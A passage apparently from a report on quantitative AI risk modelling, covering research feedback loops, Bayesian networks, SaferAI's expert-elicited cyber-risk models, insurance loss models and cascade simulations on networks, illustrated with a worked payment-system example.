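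Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If the total computation is the sum of what each process needs, Cunningham and colleagues give the overall efficiency A as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. Making the second process a hundred times as efficient raises A to only 1.98, and no further improvement to it can raise A above 2. Growth spurts, then ends when the first process becomes the bottleneck. Shortages of data, human judgment or computing power for experiments could weaken the loop in a similar way.

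Other loops could strengthen it. More capable AI can bring in revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable still. Several quantities then accumulate at once, so Cunningham and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of a table of elasticities, a test taken from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In a simple simulation from that paper, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning unbounded growth in finite time, within six years. This result is compatible with the estimate of 0.6, because the simulation assumes a degree of automation that nobody has yet demonstrated, while the estimate describes current systems and leaves out the economic loops.

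In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. The paper suggests measuring this effect with a randomised trial of how much researchers' productivity rises with extra capability. AI companies could run one by giving some of their researchers a newer model and others an older one.

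## Putting probabilities on connected pathways

A loop gain shows how far a change will grow but not how likely a failure is, and the ministry needs that probability to decide whether a measure is worth its price. For a single chain, like the one at the hospital, multiplying the probabilities of the steps is enough. Chains that share causes are harder to handle, because treating them as unrelated can understate the risk and adding their probabilities can overstate it.

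### One cause behind two conditions

In a Bayesian network, each node has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network cannot contain loops, so the payment example again omits G→R and S→M. It also omits T here to shorten the arithmetic, so R acts on D directly.

Suppose the developer comes under pressure to release quickly with a probability of 0.5. Under pressure, the released version has an undetected flaw with a probability of 0.2, and many firms rely on it with a probability of 0.8. Without pressure, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.2. The firms fail together whenever there is both a flaw and reliance. The network then factorises the probability of any combination of the four nodes, which means that it becomes a product with one term per node:

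P(R, D, M, F) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(M | R) × P(F | D, M)

Each term depends only on the node's direct causes, so the analyst has to supply fewer probabilities. With all eight nodes back in place and the two arrows still missing, the formula needs 19, compared with 255 for a table of every combination. But each missing arrow is an assumption, and the formula is wrong if the assumption is false. For example, the term P(M | R) leaves out D, which is right only if a flaw carries no further information about reliance once the analyst knows whether there was pressure.

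A failure can occur with or without pressure:

- with pressure: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.080
- without pressure: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.002

The probability of F is therefore 0.082. Multiplying the average probability of a flaw, 0.11, by the average probability of reliance, 0.5, gives 0.055. That is a third too low, because pressure tends to produce both in the same year.

Adding up pathways causes the opposite error. Suppose the ministry keeps a register with one entry for "pressure → flaw → failure" and another for "pressure → reliance → failure". Each has a probability of 0.08, since each needs pressure, a flaw and reliance. The sum is 0.16, nearly twice the right answer, because both entries describe the same failures. Double counting also occurs under an OR condition, where a flaw or reliance would be enough by itself. Adding their probabilities, 0.11 and 0.5, would give 0.61, and the analyst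 would have to subtract 0.082 because the sum counts cases with both twice.

The formula for independent risks is 1 minus the product of their chances of not occurring. It gives 0.154 for the two register entries, which is hardly more accurate than the sum because the entries are not independent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses this formula only for paths that share no nodes. If paths share nodes, the analyst has to calculate with those nodes directly.

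### Evidence and uncertain inputs

Bayesian networks take their name from Bayes' rule, which lets an analyst reason from effects back to causes. Pressure was present in 0.080 of the 0.082 total probability of failure, so learning that the firms have failed raises the probability of pressure from 0.5 to about 0.98. Evidence can also change the probability of a node that is neither a cause nor an effect of what was observed. If researchers find a flaw before anything has failed, the probability of widespread reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.082/0.11, or about 0.75, because a flaw makes it likely that the developer was in a hurry.

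But observing something is different from changing it. If the ministry paid for tests that removed the flaw, just as many firms would rely on the model. To calculate a measure's effect, the analyst changes the probabilities of the node it acts on but not those of its causes.

This ability to take in new evidence is one of the main reasons Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks for AI risk in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Where data are scarce, analysts can start with an expert's estimate and weight it as a number of imaginary cases. For example, if an expert puts the chance of a flaw under pressure at 0.2, with a weight of 10, the estimate counts as two flaws in ten releases. If ten real releases then turn up four flaws, the estimate becomes six in twenty, or 0.3. But somebody has to keep supplying the evidence, and Jackson and colleagues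 add that analysts have to review the arrows regularly as well as the numbers.

Monte Carlo sampling shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analyst thinks the probability of a flaw under pressure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35, and the probability of reliance under pressure anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The average probability of failure is still 0.082, but the middle 90 percent of the results range from 0.027 to 0.146.

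Each draw should take its answers from the same expert. Suppose one expert puts these two inputs at 0.1 and 0.6, and another puts them at 0.3 and 1. Calculating with each expert's own pair gives 0.032 and 0.152, which average 0.092. If half the draws instead combined one expert's estimate for the flaw with the other's estimate for reliance, the average would fall to 0.082, and those draws would use a pair of estimates that neither expert gave.

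### From benchmark scores to annual damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The researchers first chose nine scenarios from the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that the methodology allows. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and that AI would make easier.

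They then decompose each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They split the probability of success further into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker must complete every step (an AND condition). Within a step, the attacker may need all the techniques to succeed (AND) or at least one (OR). A "choice" gate covers cases where the attacker can try only one technique.

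The steps share causes, such as the attacker's skill, so multiplying their average probabilities would repeat the mistake that gave 0.055. The methodology lets analysts add the shared cause as a node. In the cyber models, experts instead estimate the probability of each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the AI system has a certain benchmark score. This also works in the payment example, where the probability of a flaw (0.11) times the probability of reliance given a flaw (0.745) is 0.082. With more than two steps, assuming only that the previous step succeeded still gives the exact result if success at any step implies success at all the earlier ones.

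The researchers next set a baseline without AI, based on past attacks, and had specialists review it. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. As indicators of what an AI system can do, they then chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on.

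To connect the indicators to the factors, the researchers ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with an AI system that can solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. As in other Delphi studies, the experts answer in two rounds, but here they meet to discuss their answers before the second. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. A single scenario, ransomware against small firms, required about 50 such estimates from each. A later post by SaferAI, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

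The last step is Monte Carlo sampling, which uses one expert's complete set of answers at a time. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they had none.

Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. According to the language model's explanations, AI tools might hinder or mislead such attackers, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact, because the language model often gave a narrower and more even range than the baseline. Suppose the baseline puts the damage at $1 million, with a one-in-ten chance that it is $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimate of "about $2 million" would double the most likely figure but cut the average by more than four fifths.

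The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The rank correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were no less confident when they disagreed with the group. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. In the combined result, a few very high values pulled average damage above the middle half of the samples.

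Humans and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms. Their probabilities differed by 6 percent on average, but the language model's quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the language model's. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on the language model alone, so comparisons between scenarios may reflect how the model answers questions more than how attackers behave. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

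Comparisons within the human-estimated scenario have a better basis. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* makes these by measuring how much each step obstructs an attack, using the negative logarithm of the step's probability of success. In an attack with two steps, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the harder step accounts for 77 percent of the difficulty. Without AI, gaining higher privileges on a system was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network, but with the AI of late 2025, moving through the network was the bigger obstacle. A defender could use this to decide which step to make harder. When SaferAI published the post, it had not yet tested any of its models against incident data. It was extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and it describes its approach to loss of control as more qualitative.

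### Asking about the parts or the whole

SaferAI's models assume that the main factors are independent, but the number of attackers and their success rate probably aren't, because easy profits attract more attackers. Suppose two cases are equally likely: ten attackers with a success rate of 0.1 each, or thirty with a success rate of 0.3 each. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. Treating the two factors as independent means multiplying the average number of attackers (20) by the average success rate (0.2), which gives 4.

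In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic raised this kind of problem and recommended asking experts directly about total damage. The critic argued that attacks could multiply once they become profitable, and that defenders would spend more once losses mount. Experts estimating the total may account for these effects, which a fixed formula leaves out. The critic also warned that experts could agree on each narrow question while disagreeing widely about the total, and that the organisers' formula could hide this disagreement.

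In the payment example, every expert might agree that a flaw has a probability of 0.11 and that reliance has a probability of 0.5. If the organisers multiplied the two, they would report a 0.055 probability of both as though every expert agreed with it. But an expert who knew about the developer's hurry would have put it closer to 0.082.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may each be picturing a different attack. It cited research from 1988 to 1996 that found that experts gave better estimates when they worked from the parts, but admitted that it did not know whether combining the parts cancels out the benefit of asking narrow questions. A total also doesn't show which step to defend.

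For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research organisation GovAI asked experts directly for the chance that at least one worm, a program that spreads by itself, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. When the experts assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available, their median estimate roughly tripled and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and the report describes all its estimates as highly uncertain. SaferAI would like to ask experts for both overall estimates and the detailed ones its models use, then use the overall estimates to correct the models, but had not had the time or money. Until somebody makes that comparison, there is little reason to trust either method's figures over the other's.

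### Events that nobody has listed

Both kinds of question require a scenario. SaferAI acknowledges that its selection favours familiar attacks. Its gates could account for unlisted causes through a "leak", the probability that an outcome occurs for some reason outside the graph, but SaferAI set the leak to zero for simplicity. In the payment example, a leak of 0.01 would raise the probability of failure from 0.082 to 0.091. For a catastrophe whose listed pathways add up to one in a million, the same leak would account for almost all of the estimated probability, and its value would be a guess.

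*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts with the unlisted events. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes continually moving events out of the unimagined category. One team writes detailed disaster stories, insurance underwriters estimate a probability and a loss for each, and decision-makers combine the results.

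American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In an exercise that Carpenter and colleagues quote, insurers have to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specify the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. With these details, an insurer can count the buildings and workers it insures in the affected area, even though no such attack has taken place.

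The statistical side starts from a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. If long card outages occurred once every ten years on average and cost 200 million each, the expected loss would be 20 million a year. But the chance of no outage in a given decade would be e⁻¹, or 37 percent, and an analyst who used only data from such a decade would estimate the loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues develop a more general version of this model and use it to argue that estimates are better when they include imagined events as well as historical ones. In their model, it also helps to keep the storytellers independent of the underwriters and to write stories rich in causes and possible countermeasures.

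The basic loss model is better suited than a Bayesian network to adding up damage over many years, but much worse at representing connections. It assumes that events arrive independently, so one outage never makes another more likely. An analyst could use a network to estimate how often the payment firms fail together, then use that rate in the loss model. The analyst could also draw on the stories for nodes that the network lacks. None of these methods gives a probability to events that no one has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues do not claim to eliminate that ambiguity.

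### Deciding with rough numbers

Carpenter and colleagues consider having no list of what could happen a deeper problem than not knowing the odds, because probabilities mean little when nobody can say which events they describe. Fat tails, where rare disasters account for much of the expected harm, also give reason to distrust precise figures. SaferAI's method records experts' uncertainty about an average, and its researchers expect it to underestimate the total when tails are fat.

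SaferAI replies with a historical example, WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979, but reviewers could see its assumptions and dispute them one by one. The study had also found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor failures, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such failures. The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out, attackers keep adapting to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete.

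A rough model can still help to choose between measures. Suppose that longer testing would halve the probability of a flaw, with or without pressure, and that moving firms to another model would cut the probability of reliance from 0.8 to 0.3 under pressure and from 0.2 to 0.1 without it. Testing would then lower the probability of failure from 0.082 to 0.041, and moving firms would lower it to 0.031. If the ministry distrusts the figure of 0.2 for a flaw under pressure, it can try values from 0.05 to 0.35. The probability of failure without either measure then varies from 0.022 to 0.142, but moving firms lowers it more than testing does at every value in that range.

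If likelihood bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues were a factor of ten wide, they would be too coarse for this choice, because 0.041 and 0.031 would probably fall in the same band. They would still show the value of removing the pressure altogether, which would reduce the probability of failure to 0.004.

Writing down the assumptions shows what could reverse the ranking. If moving firms reduced reliance under pressure only to 0.5, the probability of failure would be 0.051, and testing would be the better choice. The ministry would therefore learn more from a trial with a few firms than from a more precise estimate of how often a hurried developer misses a flaw.

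## Simulating how a failure spreads

In the payment example, the simultaneous failure of the firms (F) is a single event. But a failure can also start at one firm and spread, for example because the other firms have to take over its customers. To estimate how many firms would fail in that case, the ministry has to replace F with a separate node for each firm and simulate the spread.

A simulation needs a graph, a starting failure and a rule for how failures spread. The computer marks the starting node as failed, then applies the rule to all the other nodes repeatedly until nothing changes. It runs this process thousands of times, with different starting nodes or random draws.

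*Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (2009) describes many such rules in the same terms. Each node fails when its fragility becomes too high, and its failure makes its neighbours more fragile. The rules differ in how much fragility one failure adds to a neighbour. That amount can determine whether extra links make a network safer or more dangerous.

### Independent transmission

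Under the simplest rule, each failed node gets one chance to bring down each of its neighbours, and the chances are independent. If p(j, i) is the probability that the failure of j brings down i, then a working node i fails in the next step with probability

P(i fails) = 1 − Π [1 − p(j, i)]

where the product runs over the neighbours j that have just failed. With two such neighbours and a probability of 0.30 for each, the result is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The rule suits computer worms and infectious diseases, where one contact can be enough and healthy contacts offer no protection.

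Suppose each failure reaches three working nodes and brings down each with a probability of 0.30. It then causes 0.9 further failures on average, which is called the branching number. The mean size of a cascade, including the first failure, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

This is the same sum as for a loop gain below 1, and it is just as sensitive to small changes. Increasing the probability from 0.30 to about 0.317 raises the branching number to 0.95 and doubles the mean to 20. At a probability of one third, the branching number reaches 1 and the mean becomes infinite in an infinite network.

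Few cascades are also close to the mean size. When the probability is 0.30, 34 percent of cascades end with the first failure and 58 percent involve three nodes or fewer, but a small number of long cascades pull the mean up to 10. When the probability is 0.40, the branching number is 1.2, yet 56 percent of cascades die out, while the other 44 percent grow until they run short of nodes. A ministry that had seen two or three failures die out could therefore not conclude that the next one would too.

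### Thresholds

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied a rule in which a node responds to the share of its neighbours that have failed. Node i fails when

m(i)/k(i) ≥ φ(i)

where k(i) is its number of links, m(i) is the number of its neighbours that have failed, and φ(i) is its threshold. This suits nodes that can lean on the neighbours that still work, such as a shop with several equal suppliers. It also suits decisions that depend on what others do, such as whether to stop accepting a payment card.

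Suppose every node has a threshold of 0.22. One failed neighbour is a quarter of the neighbours of a node with four links, so that node fails. For a node with five links it is only a fifth, so that node survives. The same extra link has the opposite effect under independent transmission, because it gives the failure one more route. A node that failed through one of its links has *k* − 1 left, which gives these branching numbers:

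| Links per node | Independent transmission (probability 0.30) | Threshold of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 0.30 = 0.9, so cascades die out | 3, so the failure spreads everywhere |
| 5 | 4 × 0.30 = 1.2, so some cascades keep growing | 0, so the first failure is the last |

Given the same network map, an adviser who assumed independent transmission would tell the firms to stay at four links, while one who assumed thresholds would tell them to add a fifth. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a general form of this contrast for networks whose nodes have similar numbers of links: an epidemic spreads widely if the transmission rate is above 1 divided by the average number of links, while a threshold cascade spreads widely if the threshold is below that value.

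Real nodes differ in both links and thresholds. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, use a branching number that allows for this:

κ = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) p(k) F(1/k)

Here p(k) is the share of nodes with k links, z is the average number of links, and F(1/k) is the share of nodes with a threshold of 1/k or less. A node with k links is called vulnerable if its threshold is 1/k or less, because one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. If κ is above 1, the vulnerable nodes form a cluster that runs through the network, and one failure can start a global cascade. The formula doesn't give the probability or the final size of that cascade.

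In a random network where every threshold is 0.22, κ is above 1 only if the average number of links per node is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far, and above it, too few nodes are vulnerable. If each link instead transmits a failure independently with a probability of 0.30, global cascades can occur at any average above 3.3.

Under a threshold rule, whether extra links help depends on how thresholds are distributed. Suppose the average threshold is still 0.22, but thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.44. In the network with five links per node, about 45 percent of nodes (1/5 divided by 0.44) are now vulnerable. The branching number is 4 × 0.45, or 1.8, compared with 0 before. Adding links raises it towards 1/0.44, or about 2.3, so no number of extra links would make this network safe.

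This happens because each node becomes less likely to be vulnerable as it gains links, but every vulnerable node can also pass the failure to more neighbours. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that which effect is stronger depends on how many nodes have thresholds close to zero. If there are very many, extra links make cascades easier, and if there are few, extra links eventually suppress them. The ministry would therefore learn more from finding the most fragile firms than from measuring how fragile the average firm is.

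All these branching numbers assume a network with few short loops, so that two failures rarely meet at the same node. Real networks often contain groups whose members are all linked to one another. According to *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), such clustering makes threshold cascades smaller when the average number of links per node is low or high, and larger in between.

### Overload

When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them. AI services could fail in the same way. Suppose three providers each process 60 million card payments a day and can process at most 80 million. If one fails and the other two split its work equally, each has to process 90 million, and both fail. With four providers, the remaining three would each process exactly 80 million and keep running. In general, *n* equal providers can keep running after one fails if each has spare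 capacity of at least 1/(*n* − 1) of its normal load.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), applied this idea to large networks. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths through it, which is the quantity behind betweenness. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is the initial load and α is the spare capacity. After a node fails, the computer finds the new shortest paths, removes every node whose load exceeds its capacity, and repeats.

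The simulations included networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. With 20 percent spare capacity, removing the node with the highest load shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little. In networks where every node had exactly three links, even 5 percent spare capacity was enough to prevent cascades.

In a map of the western United States power grid, the loss of one high-load node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing the nodes with the most links did not cause such a collapse. Betweenness is a much better guide here than it was in the ministry's graph because this model defines a node's load as the number of shortest paths through it. Betweenness would lose that advantage if traffic took other routes.

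The order of failures can also change the result. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues' review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) compares two kinds of power-grid models. Some remove one overloaded line at a time, recalculate the currents after each removal, and produce blackouts of many sizes. Others remove all overloaded parts at once and produce blackouts in two very different size ranges. An analyst who uses an overload rule should therefore run it both ways.

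### Mutual dependence

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Some nodes fail at the start, which cuts others off from the main cluster, so they fail too. The partners of all these nodes then fail, which cuts off more nodes in the other network, and so on.

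Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial shock, and let g(x) be the share of the remaining nodes that belong to the main cluster when a random share x remains. The calculation starts with x = p and alternates between the networks:

x(next) = p × g(x)

For two random networks with an average of k links per node, the share P of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

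For a single network, the equation is the same without the square. The square turns a gradual decline into a sudden collapse. With an average of four links per node, two dependent networks that lose 35 percent of their nodes at the start end with 46 percent working. If they lose 40 percent, they end with almost none working, while a single network would still have 53 percent.

The two networks need an average of about 2.46 links per surviving node to hold together, while a single network needs 1. A single network with a few highly connected hubs copes well with random failures because they rarely hit a hub. It loses this advantage when every hub depends on a node in another network, because that node may have few links and be easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that dependent networks become more vulnerable to random failures as links are spread more unevenly among their nodes.

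There may be some warning before the networks collapse. Valdez and colleagues describe a stage near the tipping point during which the networks shrink very slowly. Intervening then could stop the cascade with few resources, if someone recognises the stage. They cite the Italian blackout of 2003, in which failures passed between the power grid and other systems, including communications.

### Partial distress

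In the rules above, a node either works or has failed. A bank that loses half its capital has not failed, but its lenders have reason to worry. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, gave each node a level of distress h between 0 and 1, where 1 means default. The impact of institution i on institution j is

W(i, j) = min(1, amount j has invested in i / capital of j)

Distress then spreads in steps:

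h(j, next) = min(1, h(j) + Σ W(i, j) h(i))

The sum covers the institutions i that became distressed in the previous step. Each institution passes on its distress only once, so a loss cannot circulate around a loop forever. The DebtRank of an institution is the share of the network's economic value that its default would affect, not counting the institution itself.

For example, suppose bank B has invested 20 million in bank A and has capital of 50 million, so A's impact on B is 0.4. Bank C has invested 30 million in B and has capital of 60 million, so B's impact on C is 0.5. If A defaults, B's distress is 0.4 and C's is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the three banks are equally valuable, A's DebtRank is (0.4 + 0.2)/3, or 0.2. A model that counted only defaults would show no spread, because neither B nor C defaults.

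Battiston and colleagues applied the method to 22 institutions that received large emergency loans from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. The institutions' average DebtRank rose from 0.08 at the start of the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. By then, many could affect more than 70 percent of the network's value on their own, although each held less than 10 percent of its assets. When all 22 started with a distress of 0.1, the total loss ranged from 22 to 65 percent, depending on the period.

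The loans between the institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues based these figures on the institutions' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007. They assumed how large the biggest impact would be and increased the impacts as the institutions' market values fell. The rise in DebtRank therefore shows what falling market values would do to a fixed network, and it doesn't show that the links themselves became more dangerous.

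The method can also miss losses because each institution passes on its distress only once, and any distress that reaches it afterwards goes no further. In another paper titled *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the method from the banks' balance sheets to avoid underestimating losses on certain networks.

### Matching the rule to the system

To choose among these rules, the ministry has to find out what happens to a firm when another firm linked to it fails. The map alone doesn't show this, because the same link can represent a route for a computer worm, a backup supplier or a loan.

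| Rule | When it fits | Effect of extra links |
|---|---|---|
| Independent transmission | One contact can be enough, whatever the others do | More exposure |
| Threshold | Working neighbours can make up for failed ones | Each failure matters less, but it has more routes |
| Overload | Other nodes take over the work of a failed one | The extra work is shared more widely |
| Mutual dependence | Nodes in two systems need each other | Links within a system hold it together, while dependence between systems spreads failures |
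| Partial distress | Losses weaken a node before it fails | Depends on the size of each loss relative to the node's capital |

One network may need several rules for how failures spread. An agreement among the payment firms to process one another's transactions in an emergency would reduce overload. But if it also required them to connect their computer systems, it would create new routes for a worm. The ministry could simulate both effects and compare the results with and without the agreement.

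Valdez and colleagues stress that physicists' models of this kind demonstrate mechanisms and do not make precise predictions about a particular system. Such predictions would require technical details that the models leave out. Testing is needed to show how well the models match real power grids and banks.

### Groups that fail together

Ordinary links can also lose information about which nodes fail together. Suppose firms A, B and C all fail in one simulation run. In another set of runs, A fails with B, B with C, and A with C, but all three never fail in the same run. A graph that links every pair that has failed together would show the same triangle in both cases. A hypergraph can distinguish them because it can store {A, B, C} as one hyperedge. This hyperedge records a shared outcome, unlike the one from D and M to F.

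*HYDRA* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to look for weak points in satellite internet networks. It addresses how to find nodes that have few links but still cause large cascades, a problem that an analyst of AI risk could also face.

The simulation covered part of the Starlink network, selected from about 9,300 satellites with real orbital data. It had 12 radio beams per satellite, 800 groups of users in eight cities, and 10 gateways, the ground stations that connect the satellites to the internet. It generated traffic from population figures and regional usage. When a node failed, the simulation rerouted its traffic, removed any node that became overloaded, and repeated this until the network settled. The nodes that failed in each run formed one hyperedge.

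Each node's score, its hyper-bridge centrality, is

score(v) = average share of the network that fails when v fails first / log(1 + number of links of v)

Gateways and the beams that serve them had the highest average scores. The scores also changed quickly as the satellites moved. The average for gateways rose from 0.07 to 1.33 at one point, so an analysis of a single snapshot could have missed the danger.

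Yuan and colleagues then simulated attacks that reduced the capacity of up to 2 percent of the nodes. When the attacks cut capacity by 70 or 80 percent, choosing targets by this score caused 24.1 percent more damage than choosing them by degree or PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality, and 8.2 percent more than choosing them by betweenness. With cuts of 60 percent or less, the choice of measure made hardly any difference.

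The damage figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The paper defines damage as the number of failed nodes divided by the number attacked, but it reports a value of about 1 percent and attributes the low value to the large number of user terminals. That explanation makes more sense if damage is the share of all nodes in the network that failed.

The finding that dangerous nodes have few links also follows partly from the formula. If two nodes each bring down 10 percent of the network, and one has two links and the other 20, the node with two links scores almost three times as high. The correlation between the score and the number of links is weak, at −0.15, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as strong. The score uses only the number of nodes that fail in each run, so an analyst could calculate it without a hypergraph.

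An analyst using the method could leave out the division and rank nodes by the damage they cause. A separate column for the number of links would still reveal the inconspicuous nodes. The hyperedges would be useful for a different purpose, such as finding groups of firms that fail together often enough to need separate backups. The study used synthetic traffic, and Yuan and colleagues say their results reflect potential structural risk, not the load on the real network.

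### Fitting a cascade model to global risks

The parameters of a cascade model can also come from past events. In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) tried this for risks as different as water shortages, financial crises and cyberattacks.

Szymanski and colleagues built their map from data behind the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks. More than 1,000 experts rated how likely each of 50 risks was to occur within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each expert could also name up to ten pairs of risks that influence each other most. The researchers linked two risks if at least one expert had named them as a pair. This gave 515 links, an average of 20.6 per risk.

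For the history, they searched news reports, academic articles, websites and Wikipedia, and recorded whether each of the 50 risks was active in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012, which produced 7,800 entries. They compare their fitted model to a city where some houses catch fire by themselves and others catch fire from burning neighbours. Owners rebuild at a rate that doesn't depend on the neighbours.

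The model first turns a risk's average rating L into a number between 0 and 1, p = (L − 1)/4. An inactive risk with n active neighbours becomes active in the next month with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(α + βn)

An active risk stays active for another month with probability

1 − (1 − p)^γ

The parameter α governs how risks start by themselves, β governs how they spread to other risks, and γ governs how long they last. The model extends independent transmission by allowing risks to start spontaneously and to recur after they end.

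Szymanski and colleagues searched for the values that made the recorded history most probable. Converted to months, the values are about α = 0.0030, β = 0.0012 and γ = 3.6. With these values, a risk rated 3 has a 0.2 percent chance of starting in a given month if no neighbour is active, and 1 percent if ten are. Once active, it lasts about a year on average.

They compared models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded history, where a value closer to zero means a better fit:

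| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Experts' ratings and links | −415.6 |
| Experts' ratings, no spread between risks | −420.1 |
| Same likelihood for every risk, same influence for every pair | −437.1 |

Adding links improves the model's fit significantly (at the 1 percent level) but by only 4.5 units, while the ratings improve it by 17 units even without any spread. Counting how many experts named each pair did not improve the fit.

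The gain from the links is also weaker evidence for the map than it seems, because a worldwide recession could activate many risks at around the same time and the model would count some of this as spread. Refitting the model with the same ratings but shuffled links would help check the map. If the shuffled map fitted nearly as well, the experts' particular links would have added little. The comparison did not include a model with shuffled links.

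Szymanski and colleagues then simulated the fitted model. On average, about 14 of the 50 risks were active at any time. Severe income disparity was active 90 percent of the time and also had the highest contagion potential, the average number of other risks that a risk activates directly. Cyberattacks often started by themselves but had little contagion potential. In another simulation, after the first risk started, risks could only be activated by other risks. Even so, a cascade that began with a water supply crisis had a more than 1 percent chance of lasting over 10,000 months (more than 800 years). The modelled risks therefore strongly sustain one another, but this result extrapolates 13 years of data to a period in which societies would surely change.

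The ranking of the risks depends heavily on their ratings. In the model, a higher rating makes a risk start more often, be triggered more easily by its neighbours and last longer, which gives it more months to spread. Four of the five risks with the highest contagion potential are also among the five with the highest ratings. Because the links have no direction, the risks that spread most easily are also the ones most easily triggered by others. A ministry could not use the links to decide which of two linked risks to address first.

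When Szymanski and colleagues varied the experts' ratings, the fit remained stable and average activity changed by no more than 3 percent. They did not vary the links or the record of events in the same way. They also measured the fit on the same 13 years they had used to set the parameters, so the results do not show whether the model could predict events outside that period. They suggest collecting better historical data, letting the parameters change over time and treating chronic risks differently from sporadic ones.

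None of the 50 risks on the 2013 list is specifically about AI. The closest are cyberattacks and massive digital misinformation. Researchers could add AI to such a map with only a new survey question, but any link between AI and, say, misinformation would still reflect respondents' opinions. To estimate the link's strength, researchers would also need a history of months when the AI risk was active and months when it was not, and no such history exists for the most severe AI risks.

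## Measured spread of errors between AI agents

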